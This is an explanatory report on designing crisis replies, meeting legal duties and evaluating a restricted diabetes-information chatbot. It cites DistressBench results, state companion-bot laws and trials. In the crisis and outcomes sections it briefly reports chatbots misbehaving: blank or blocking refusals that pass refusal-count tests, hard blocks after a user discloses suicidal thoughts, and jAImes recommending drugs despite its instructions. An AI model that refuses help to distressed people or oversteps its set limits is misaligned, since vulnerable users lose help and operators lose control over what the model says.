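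This works only within a single visit. A chatbot that keeps no history can't connect a man's question about missed doses on Monday with his question about sleeping badly on Thursday, but keeping a history creates risks to his privacy. People who know a patient's history also miss the danger. Peart and colleagues cite a British review of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88 percent of them to be at low or no immediate risk. A link to urgent help should therefore stay on the screen whether or not a detector has found anything.

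## What should the chatbot say and do when a user is distressed?

After a detector flags a message, the chatbot should respond differently to someone who is tired of finger-prick tests than to someone who may be thinking of suicide. The diabetes charity therefore needs several responses of increasing urgency, in wording that its nurses have agreed in advance.

### Four replies for a diabetes charity

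When a user is upset in an ordinary way, as in "so fed up with pricking my finger, do i really have to do it every day", the chatbot should acknowledge the feeling in one sentence and then answer the question.

> That does get wearing. Not everyone with type 2 diabetes needs to test every day. It depends on your treatment. Our leaflet on testing explains who needs to and why. It's best to check with your diabetes team before you change how often you test.

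Giving a helpline number to a user who is only grumbling would treat the grumble as an illness. A number makes more sense when the distress is serious, as in "not slept properly since they told me, cant face work, am i going to go blind". The chatbot should answer this user's question and also offer support.

> I'm sorry, that sounds frightening. Most people with diabetes don't lose their sight, and regular eye screening can find problems early, when they are easier to treat. Please tell your GP this week that you aren't sleeping and can't face work. If you'd like to talk to someone sooner, our nurses answer the helpline from 9 to 5, Monday to Friday.

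The fact about eyesight matters as much as the referral, since fear of blindness may be what is keeping her awake.

When a message suggests suicidal thoughts, the chatbot should pause its ordinary answer and give crisis contacts. For example, if a man writes that he has stopped taking his tablets because he can't see the point any more, the reply could name Samaritans, a charity whose volunteers answer calls at any hour.

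> I'm sorry things feel this bad. Are you having thoughts of ending your life? If you are, or you're not sure, you can call Samaritans free on 116 123, day or night. If you might act on those thoughts, or have already hurt yourself, call 999 now. I'm a computer program and nobody is watching this chat, so please tell a person how you feel.

He may only mean that the tablets don't seem to work, and the question lets him explain that. The charity has to prepare a response to each possible answer before the chatbot asks. Whatever he answers, the chatbot should return to the tablets before the conversation ends, because stopping treatment is itself dangerous.

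A reply is most urgent when the user needs an ambulance. For example, someone who takes insulin might write, "cant keep water down, breathing fast, meter just says HI". "HI" means their blood sugar is too high for the meter to display.

> This could be an emergency. Call 999 now, or ask someone near you to call. Tell them you have diabetes, you can't keep water down, you're breathing fast and your meter shows HI. Don't wait for another reply here.

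This reply leaves out sympathy and leaflets because each extra sentence delays the call. A similar reply would suit someone who has taken an overdose.

There is no agreed standard yet for how generative chatbots should respond to a crisis. But Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) find in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* that guidance from the World Health Organization and the UK government shares some minimum expectations. A chatbot should detect signs of crisis, match its response to the level of risk, avoid encouraging dependence, and pass people at high risk to human or emergency help.

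*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed principles, adapted from programmes that train teachers, religious leaders and other non-clinicians to help people in crisis reach care. In its reply to the man, the chatbot follows several of them by asking about risk directly, mentioning suicide openly and admitting its limits. It does less well on two others, which are to keep supporting the person during the referral and to work out a feasible next step together. Adding "Is there someone who could sit with you while you call?" would help with both.

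The language model can write the two milder replies from the leaflets, but the software should print the other two as fixed text.

### Fixed screens, blocks, referrals and alerts

Existing chatbots differ mainly in how they handle the conversation after a message triggers an alarm. CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong, suspends its normal replies if a message contains an expression such as "suicidal", "death" or "giving up", and shows a fixed screen of hotlines that the user can dial directly. At its best, this design gives every user the right numbers at any hour and prevents the model from writing something harmful.

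In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, Lo, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten people with depression and eight clinicians try a prototype with a safety check that switched from the conversation to a screen of hotlines. Some found the switch abrupt, and harmless slang could trigger it, such as an exclamation that contains the Chinese word for "die" but means "oh no". On a diabetes website, a check triggered by "giving up" would interrupt people who wanted help with giving up sugar. The clinicians considered a safety check of this kind non-negotiable, but they criticised this one for having no step between conversation and hotlines. The team used this feedback to draw up safeguards that show the hotlines beside the conversation instead.

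A fixed response can also seem cold when it doesn't fit. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a social worker testing the chatbot Wysa told it she was being abused, and it offered her a grounding exercise.

Clare, a commercial mental health chatbot, has a stricter policy. When its software detects suicidal thoughts or severe distress, it directs the user to hotlines and blocks further use (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2025, *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*). The best argument for a block is that a long conversation with a language model could make a crisis worse, while a block makes it clear that the person needs human help. But someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts, perhaps for the first time, may feel abandoned. In the study, 36 percent of 527 users said they tried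 Clare partly to avoid embarrassment, and a block may lead such people to keep quiet next time.

Clare's software also flags too much on purpose, and human moderators sort out the false alarms. Some of the people it blocks will therefore have been in no danger. If the diabetes charity blocked users in the same way, it would also cut people like this off from its advice on low blood sugar.

SARHAchat probably has the policy that best suits a restricted health chatbot. It is a RAG system that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health from vetted guidance. *Trust-Centered Design and Feasibility Evaluation of an AI-Enabled Conversational Health Tool* (Brennan, 2026) describes how it responds to messages about dangers such as sexual assault, partner violence or a mental health crisis. It uses supportive wording, makes clear that it can't assess or diagnose, and refers the user to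 a clinician or a named American hotline. A woman who mentions a violent partner can therefore get the domestic violence hotline and not just a general number, but she has to make the call herself, possibly with her partner nearby. Brennan's pilot will not start recruiting until January 2027, so there are no results yet on whether users follow these referrals.

An operator can also alert its staff, as Rosie's software does for new mothers. An expert panel convened by a medical journal recommends emergency protocols that bring in a person during a crisis (Rizzo, Mozgai and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Consensus Best Practices for the Safe, Ethical, and Effective Design*). Staff who receive an alert can find out whether the user is safe, but only if they are awake and trained and have a way to reach anonymous users.

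CARES-MDD plans to let people use pseudonyms but have them agree at the start that the team may contact them in an emergency. The people with depression who tried it accepted oversight by clinicians and valued that their own psychiatrists would not see intimate details. Other patients may be warier. Lo and colleagues also surveyed young psychiatric outpatients, and 22 of the 65 who explained what stopped them from sharing their troubles mentioned privacy. If the diabetes charity asked everyone for a telephone number before the chat began, it would probably lose some of the people who came because the chat was anonymous. It could instead offer a call from a nurse after an alarm and state when the nurse will ring, because an alert that nobody reads until Monday is dangerous if the user believes help is on its way.

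### Giving a number that works

All these designs depend on correct contact details. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often gave inaccurate information about them. A model trained mostly on American text may well refer someone in Leeds to 988, the American suicide line, which is no help there.

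The charity's list of places to ask should therefore include crisis contacts by country, with opening hours, for the software to insert. A nurse can ring each number once a month. If the chatbot doesn't know the user's country, it can show the British contacts, label them as British, and ask where the user is.

The chatbot should also give a phone number promptly and make it easy to call. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a specific number to call in an emergency. Two of them, Claude and a Character.ai chatbot, did so two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts, and the user would have had to type the number in by hand. On a phone, the charity's number should be a button that starts the call.

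### What operators report about crises

Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of generative mental health chatbots, conducted in eleven countries and published between 2023 and 2025. Crisis protocols varied widely. The most common protocol was to direct people to helplines and emergency services, but several studies described only a general instruction to seek help elsewhere. Most studies reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

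Only two of the 21 studies reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, meaning harmful or unwanted occurrences during a study, and none defined what counted as one. Of these two, the Woebot study recorded four instances of undesired behaviour by the chatbot, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. In the other, a trial of Therabot, clinicians supervised every reply and had to correct the chatbot 13 times, for example when it gave inappropriate medical advice. Another chatbot, HopeBot, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.

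Most of these chatbots offered a form of therapy, so the figures don't measure how often people in crisis use a chatbot that answers from leaflets. They still show that a lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety. Five of the studies also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, who would have been the hardest test of the protocols.

The charity can avoid the problem of definition by deciding before launch which events to count. Its list might include crisis messages that received an ordinary answer, contact details that didn't work, urgent advice withheld because of a false alarm, and any complaint that a reply made someone feel worse.

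### Why refusal is the wrong measure

Many safety tests count how often a model refuses. That works for a request for bomb-making instructions, where a refusal prevents harm. But when a person writes that they want to die, a model can pass the test with a polite refusal that gives them none of the help they need.

*DistressBench*, published by the company Scale AI in October 2026, measures what the reply contains. It has 718 conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress. For each one, the clinicians and crisis counsellors who wrote the users' side also agreed on a list of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. The table groups these items into seven dimensions and shows the weighted share that the median and the best of 25 models achieved on each.

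| Dimension | What a good reply does | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Recognises the distress and its type | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Compassionate engagement | Shows empathy without flattery or posing as human | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| De-escalation | Suggests steps that could reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Actionable resources | Gives correct crisis contacts for the place | 70.3% | 86.6% |
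| Disclaimers | Makes clear that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| Moralization | Avoids shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Harmless response | Suggests nothing dangerous | 94.5% | 97.0% |

The models were very good at avoiding harmful or preachy statements but much worse at offering practical help. One of them returned no text in 7.5 percent of conversations, and a test that counts refusals would have scored each blank reply as a success. That model's filter blocked 34.2 percent of conversations in which the user grew more agitated but only 0.8 percent of those about planning a suicide.

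In 35.3 percent of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step that the clinicians had specified for pointing the user to help, such as naming a particular crisis service. The share ranged from 15.9 percent for the strongest model to 69.6 percent for the weakest.

The team examined 200 of the conversations in which a model recognised a crisis but missed an action, and 94.5 percent still offered some route to human help. The other 5.5 percent offered none. If the same holds for all the recognised crises with a missed action (35.3 percent), the models offered no route to help in about one recognised crisis in fifty. That is still far too many for a service that can print a telephone number automatically. In about a fifth of the longer conversations the team examined, the model had given a route to help earlier but left it out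 of the final reply. A permanent on-screen link to urgent help would cover these gaps.

A better instruction might also help. The team showed the models pairs of replies, one that met a criterion the models had missed and one that did not. The models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion after reading the criterion, but without it they tended to prefer their own reply. An operator therefore shouldn't let the model decide whether a reply should include a crisis contact.

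Three AI models judged the replies by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, they agreed with three clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another, and the clinicians' labels gave a similar rate of missed resources (38.0 percent). A different set of AI judges gave lower scores but almost the same ranking. The AI judges therefore seem reliable on single criteria, but there is only weak evidence that the total score matches a clinician's overall opinion of a reply.

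The simulated users are a bigger limitation. Their messages were fixed in advance, usually three to a conversation, so the users couldn't take offence, calm down or leave to ring someone. Longer replies also scored higher. The top model's replies had a median length of 747 words, which few people in crisis will read. After an adjustment for length, the model fell from first to seventh place. The criteria were also based on American services, and the models ran as general assistants, so the charity would need to run its own test with its own system prompt and British contacts.

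By these criteria, the reply to the man who stopped his tablets does well on resources and disclaimers but poorly on de-escalation. Asking who could sit with him improves the reply, and the nurses could add another step, such as moving to a room with other people.

### How long should the conversation go on?

Kaveladze and colleagues object to chatbots that respond to a crisis with a standard referral and little else. They argue that developers choose this design to limit liability, and that it fails people who have nobody else to turn to or have had bad experiences with hotlines. A teenager who mentions distress for the first time may feel rebuffed by a templated reply. The researchers want the chatbot to stay in the conversation, help the person find a next step that suits them, and let them practise calling a crisis line. Their proposals cover adults and older adolescents, and they call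 for stricter limits with younger children.

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, support this view with a survey of 53 American adults who had used AI in a mental health crisis. About a third had turned to it because they feared other people's judgement, and about a quarter because they didn't want to be a burden. In *Crisis-line workers' perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, one volunteer describes a similar worry among texters, who apologise for making someone listen. Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 mental health advocates and clinicians, and conclude that a chatbot should help users connect with other people. It might ask whether the user has somewhere or someone to go to the next day.

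Others want the chatbot to hand over to a person much sooner. The students in *I Don't Trust AI* all had experience of counselling, and nearly all of them agreed that crises should be left to trained people. One said that AI is good at "following protocol, not adapting to the situation". The therapists who compared seven chatbots with human therapists found that the chatbots were not directive enough in a crisis and were poor at assessing risk. Zuromski and colleagues, who write about under-18s, add that a warm reply may persuade someone that they have had enough help, and so delay them from telling a parent or a professional.

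Both teams have a stake in this question. Half of Kaveladze's team work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells a general chatbot, and the team suggests legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines. Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, whose human counsellors answer people in crisis by text. But the teams disagree less than they seem to. Both consider a telephone number on its own insufficient, and Kaveladze's team wants chatbots to tell users that trained people are more reliable.

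A restricted health chatbot should probably keep a conversation about distress short, because it has a collection of leaflets about diabetes and no training in crisis support. It can reasonably ask whether the person is safe, give the contacts, ask what makes it hard to call and suggest an opening sentence, such as "I've been having thoughts of suicide and I don't know what to say." All of these messages can be written in advance. The chatbot should not attempt counselling or draw up a safety plan. It should keep the chat open, because the person may still need to know what to do about a missed dose.

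### What happens to users afterwards

There is little evidence on outcomes. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 60 percent of respondents took a constructive step after talking to the AI: 22 percent used a coping technique it had suggested, 20 percent sought professional care and 18 percent talked to someone they knew. Another 16 percent went to sleep. None contacted a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one, and one respondent was frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

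That last result is weak evidence against referrals, although people now use it to argue against them. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts, so many of the others may have seen no reason to call. The team recruited people who had chosen AI in a crisis, and more than half had never tried a helpline. The study also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many would have taken the same steps without a chatbot.

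Patients at a German university clinic were less positive than participants in the American survey, where 79 percent were satisfied. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, 121 of 197 patients had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 67.7 percent of those had found it unhelpful. How each study recruited participants could explain much of the difference. The German patients were all seeking psychotherapy, so the sample would miss anyone who didn't seek it because a chatbot had helped them enough.

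Referrals do help some people. In *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, 11 of 15 users of online mental health programmes had received emergency numbers. One was glad to have the numbers for Samaritans and the charity Mind on troubled nights, while another felt the programme put the same "boilerplate" into every conversation. Users tended to welcome the referral if they had found the programme itself helpful, but not if it had frustrated them. If the same is true of health chatbots, the quality of their ordinary answers may affect whether users follow their advice in a crisis.

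Zuromski and colleagues found no study that followed young chatbot users over time to see how the conversations affected their suicide risk or whether they sought help. The nearest evidence comes from text services with human counsellors, which seem to reduce distress in the short term but have not been shown to reduce suicidal behaviour. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot that connects the user directly to a counsellor works better than one that gives a phone number. Outside chatbots, programmes based on asking people what stops them from using a crisis service and then addressing that obstacle have shown promise.

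Some companies now let users contact a hotline from within the chat, but they haven't published how many users do so. The diabetes charity could count how often people press the Samaritans button, without recording who they are, and publish the total. A press doesn't prove that a call went through or that it helped, so the charity could also ask whether the person reached someone the next time they open the chat on the same device.

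## Which laws apply to a chatbot that only gives health information?

Like any website, the diabetes charity's chatbot has to comply with the law on privacy, negligence and advertising. Because it is software that talks to people about their health, it may also come under medical device rules, the European Union's AI Act, and American state laws on companion and therapy chatbots.

### When software becomes a medical device

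In the EU, the UK and the US, whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The main evidence of that intention is the software's label, instructions and advertising. The consultancy OpenRegulatory explains in *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) that how the software works matters far less. Two chatbots could use the same model and answer from the same leaflets, and only the one advertised to "find out what's causing your symptoms" might be a device.

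EU regulators interpret this text in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025). To count as a medical device, software must, among other things, do more than store, send or simply search for information, and it must do so for the benefit of individual patients. A chatbot that rewrites leaflets probably does more than a simple search, so its status depends on whether it addresses an individual's case, which scientific literature and generic treatment pathways do not do.

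Judgments of the EU's Court of Justice are legally binding, unlike the guidance. In the 2017 *Snitem* case, about French prescribing software, the court ruled that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect excessive doses or drug interactions. A chatbot that works out an insulin dose from a user's blood sugar reading would almost certainly be a medical device too.

Great Britain applies a similar test under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, usually treats dose calculators and symptom trackers as devices. It warns in its guidance that a general disclaimer such as "this is not a medical device" doesn't work if the manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere.

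In the US, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists software for general patient education as an example of a product that is not a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals, so a chatbot for patients can't rely on that exemption.

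The table applies these tests to features that the charity might consider. The answers are interpretation, not settled law.

| Feature | Probably a device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the leaflet on low blood sugar | No | Gives general information |
| Asks which tablets the user takes, then shows the matching leaflet | Unclear | Uses a personal fact, but only to choose general text |
| Sorts symptoms into "pharmacist", "GP" and "999" | Yes | Assesses one person's condition |
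| Tells a man that nerve damage is causing his tingling feet | Yes | Makes a diagnosis |
| Records blood sugar readings and warns of a trend | Yes | Monitors a disease |
| Calculates an insulin dose | Yes | Guides one person's treatment |

Some features that make a chatbot safer also make it more like a medical device. A fixed message that tells anyone on insulin who is vomiting and breathing fast to call 999 does little more than a leaflet with the same warning. But the more personal facts the chatbot collects, and the more levels of urgency it distinguishes, the harder it is to call it an information service. The charity should get legal advice on such safety rules before launch, and should not drop a useful one just to avoid regulation.

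### The German Parkinson's chatbot

jAImes is a RAG chatbot that the German foundation Parkinson Stiftung opened to the public in November 2025. The foundation offers it for general information about Parkinson's disease, and its system prompt forbids it to interpret symptoms as a diagnosis, give doses or recommend changes to treatment. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, report the conclusions of an external legal assessment. It found that jAImes is not a medical device under the EU regulation, because its intended purpose is limited to general information.

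The assessment also found that jAImes is not one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. It is covered by Article 50, which since August 2, 2026 has required that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. jAImes already told users this before their first question. The foundation also chose to monitor the chatbot after launch, although the Act requires such monitoring only for high-risk systems.

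jAImes is meant to direct suicidal users to emergency services, which raises the question of whether it monitors their mental health. Lange and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the response is a fixed safety measure and the staff who later review conversations can't identify or follow up any user. An operator whose staff contact users after an alarm, as Rosie's did, couldn't use the second part of that argument. That doesn't make its chatbot a device, but its lawyers would have to consider the question afresh.

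The assessment is a legal opinion on one product and doesn't bind any court or regulator. The developer's founder and the foundation's president are among the paper's authors. Still, the reasoning follows the regulation closely and should apply to similar chatbots. A chatbot is harder to classify when its behaviour departs from its stated purpose, as when jAImes sometimes recommended particular drugs despite its instructions. One such answer probably doesn't change the intended purpose. But an operator that knew its chatbot regularly gave such advice, and did nothing about it, would find the stated purpose much harder to defend.

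Lange and colleagues accept that jAImes would need a new assessment if it moved towards individual advice or symptom tracking. In *Software under the medical devices regulations*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons also cites EU guidance that changes to medical software can alter its legal status or risk class. Becoming a device is expensive. In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before release. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a device that needs this assessment is also a high-risk AI system. The charity should therefore check its stated purpose against the chatbot's actual answers whenever it adds a feature or changes the model.

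### Does a health chatbot count as a companion?

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). These laws can affect foreign operators. California's applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, which on its wording could include a British charity with an open website.

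California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for certain purposes, such as customer service or "productivity and analysis related to source information". A chatbot that answers from leaflets may fit the last exclusion, but the law doesn't define that phrase.

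Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that the bill's definition might include ordinary website chatbots. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that a chatbot need not be built for companionship to fall under it, but must be able to recall past interactions and meet social needs when prompted.

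*Companion Chatbots* (California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, 2026) describes companion chatbots more narrowly, as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and similar purposes. That analysis concerned a later bill, and the definition itself doesn't mention marketing. Eichen and Leong's reading fits the text better. If they are right, a health chatbot with no memory of earlier visits, no human persona and no small talk is probably not a companion chatbot.

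New York's definition is clearer. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* (Public.Law), the system must be designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

- retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the conversation
- asking unprompted questions about emotions
- keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

A chatbot that keeps no record of earlier visits therefore falls outside the law. The charity should be careful about having it ask returning users whether they reached a crisis line, because the chatbot would need some record of the earlier visit and would be raising a sensitive subject unprompted. A series of such questions might begin to simulate a relationship, though a single one hardly would.

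Restricted health chatbots are most likely to fall under the laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, which take effect in 2027. Tobey and colleagues explain that these laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which a diabetes chatbot does. All five have exceptions for business purposes or other narrow functions, but a charity's health information chatbot may not qualify. An operator with users in these states should assume the law applies unless a lawyer finds a suitable exception.

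### What the crisis protocol must contain

In California, the operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or mentions self-harm, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish details of the protocol and, from July 1, 2027, report each year how many referrals the chatbot made, leaving out personal information. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

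New York requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a referral to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). Penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The charity's fixed crisis reply would meet most of both states' requirements if the software gives American users the 988 line instead of Samaritans.

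All twelve laws require a crisis protocol and a notice that the user is talking to an AI system. Tobey and colleagues found these main differences as of September 1, 2026:

| Provision | States |
|---|---|
| Already in effect | California, Hawaii, New York |
| Taking effect in 2027 | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington |
| Further steps for repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
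| No additional protections for minors | New York, Rhode Island |
| Duty to estimate users' ages | Colorado, and Georgia in some cases |

Oregon's law is the most specific about what happens after a referral. If the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the operator must use clinical best practice and expertise to decide how the chatbot intervenes further. Hawaii's law and California's 2025 law refer to clinical practice indirectly, by requiring "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, though Tobey and colleagues find such a reference only in Hawaii's.

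California added stricter rules on September 10, 2026, when its governor signed Adam's Law. Operators of companion chatbots will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Most duties begin on July 1, 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that allow children to use their chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat them, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and regulated as a medical device. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

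An anonymous website would struggle to meet these duties. Eichen and Leong expect California's proposed age-check regulations to set the standard for chatbots used through a browser, and under those regulations a user's own statement of age would not be enough. A health charity therefore has a practical reason to leave out the memory and persona that could make its chatbot count as a companion.

More changes are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. A federal executive order has also created uncertainty about state AI laws, although it can't override them the way an act of Congress could, the law firm Nelson Mullins explains in *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

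### What the bans on AI therapy leave open

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws devoted to mental health chatbots, including ones in Utah and Delaware. The lists differ partly because Utah regulates these chatbots without banning them.

Illinois's 2025 law forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. But it exempts educational resources and self-help materials that are available to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. A chatbot that summarises the charity's leaflet on coping with a diagnosis should fit this exemption. One that leads a depressed user through a course of cognitive behavioural therapy would be much closer to the ban, especially if the charity advertised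 it as treatment. Colorado's companion law also restricts claims to be other kinds of licensed professional, so naming a chatbot "your diabetes dietitian" would be risky there.

California's legislature approved its own ban, SB 903, in August 2026, but the governor vetoed it on September 30 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The bill would have prohibited psychotherapy through companion chatbots. It would also have required licensed professionals to review and approve some uses of AI, including detecting mental states and performing triage (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Read broadly, the review requirement could have conflicted with the state's existing duty to respond to suicidal messages, since software has to detect such messages before it can respond. A similar bill could avoid this conflict by explicitly exempting crisis detection.

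### Distress that the laws don't mention

The California and New York crisis duties apply only to suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They don't require a chatbot to help someone who hasn't slept or eaten properly since a diagnosis, a woman whose husband hides her insulin, or a man with symptoms of ketoacidosis. Several other states' laws also cover severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence towards others. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires transparency about AI but doesn't require a chatbot to respond to distress.

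Even for suicidal thoughts, the California and New York laws leave much for the operator to decide. They set no minimum accuracy for detection and no limit on false alarms. They also don't specify whether a remark such as "can't see the point any more" counts as an expression of suicidal thoughts when the user may only mean the point of taking his tablets, or whether the chatbot should keep answering health questions after a referral.

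An operator that follows these laws could still be liable if its chatbot harms someone. California's 2025 law expressly leaves duties under other laws in place, and a court hearing a negligence claim may ask what a careful health charity would have foreseen. A diabetes charity, for example, would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen ketoacidosis.

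## How well do these chatbots work in trials and in real use?

Restricting a chatbot makes it somewhat less wide-ranging and conversational, but should improve its answers. Researchers have tested this by asking restricted and general chatbots the same questions. A few have also studied how restricted chatbots behaved when patients used them.

### Comparisons with general chatbots

*Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement* (Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared four chatbots on 30 questions about diet and heart disease, such as which cooking oils to use. One was Llama 3 (70B) with about 15,000 words of trusted text from the American Heart Association. The others were Llama 3 on its own, GPT-4o and Perplexity, which searches the web. Each chatbot answered every question three times, and three reviewers scored the answers against the Association's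 guidelines.

| Average score | Llama 3 with the collection | Llama 3 alone | GPT-4o | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Consistency between attempts (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Citing a guideline (0 to 2) | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Harm (0 to 1, lower is better) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 11.1 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

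Llama 3 did far better with the collection than without it, which is good evidence that the collection helped. The advantage over the other two chatbots is less certain. Chance could explain the differences in harm, and a chatbot that gave no harmful answers to 30 questions could still have a true rate of harmful answers of up to 12 percent. "Harm" was also defined broadly enough to include a flat recommendation of one egg a day, which the reviewers thought could be wrong for people with high cholesterol.

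The test also suited the restricted chatbot. The reviewers, three of the paper's authors, marked answers against the Association's guidance, and the collection had explicit guidance on 28 of the 30 questions. An answer got full marks for citing a guideline if it named one and gave a working link, whether or not its advice matched the guideline. The restricted chatbot got full marks every time, although some of its other links led to pages that didn't exist. Its answers were also the hardest to read, about three grades above the level experts recommend for the public.

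LiVersa, a chatbot for liver disease from the University of California, San Francisco, had more mixed results. In *Development of a Liver Disease-Specific Large Language Model Chat Interface*, Ge, Sun and colleagues describe building it from 30 guidance documents by the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases. LiVersa answered all ten questions in a knowledge test correctly when it had to reply yes or no, but three of its full explanations were not completely correct. For the 2024 published version of the study, Ge and colleagues also asked 15 liver specialists to judge answers to ten questions. The specialists rated LiVersa more accurate than ChatGPT 4 but less comprehensive and less safe.

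*Generative AI in hepatology* reports that LiVersa itself ran on a version of GPT-4, so a weaker model probably doesn't explain the lower ratings. Ge and colleagues attribute LiVersa's deficiencies to the small number of documents in its collection. Gaps in a collection can make an answer less safe as well as shorter, because the missing information may be a warning.

Both comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, and general models have improved a great deal since. *Making Chatbots more human*, a review of language models in ophthalmology, reports that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by about 29 points on the reasoning questions of a medical benchmark. ChatGPT-5.5 later gave acceptable answers to 88 percent of Xiao and colleagues' questions about the lungs without any documents. A leaflet adds little accuracy when the model can already answer correctly without it. If an operator keeps an old model,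 its restricted chatbot may even be less accurate than the free general one on its users' phones.

General chatbots still vary in quality, though. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* tested five of them in April 2026 and found substantial differences in safety and accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Copilot and Gemini gave highly accurate but only moderately complete answers to patients' questions about cancer tablets.

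An operator can also use a newer model with its own collection. The most useful comparison would therefore be to test one current model on the same patients' questions with and without the collection, with doctors rating the answers blind. Parameswaran and colleagues came close to this with the two versions of Llama 3, but that model is now old and the questions came from a dietitian rather than patients.

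### Trials with patients and doctors

Researchers seldom test these systems in real use. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of health care systems that use retrieval. In 140 of the studies, researchers tested the systems only offline, away from any clinic or live service. Only 45 included a formal safety evaluation.

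In *Generative AI Chatbot for Diabetes Management*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe DTalksBot, a diabetes chatbot from Seoul National University that they built on GPT-4 with vetted material from sources such as the Korean Diabetes Association. Twenty-four people with diabetes used it for 20 minutes each and asked 643 questions. In the largest group, 281 questions, they wanted advice on their own situation. One participant who had used an insulin pump for six years asked whether they could switch to tablets.

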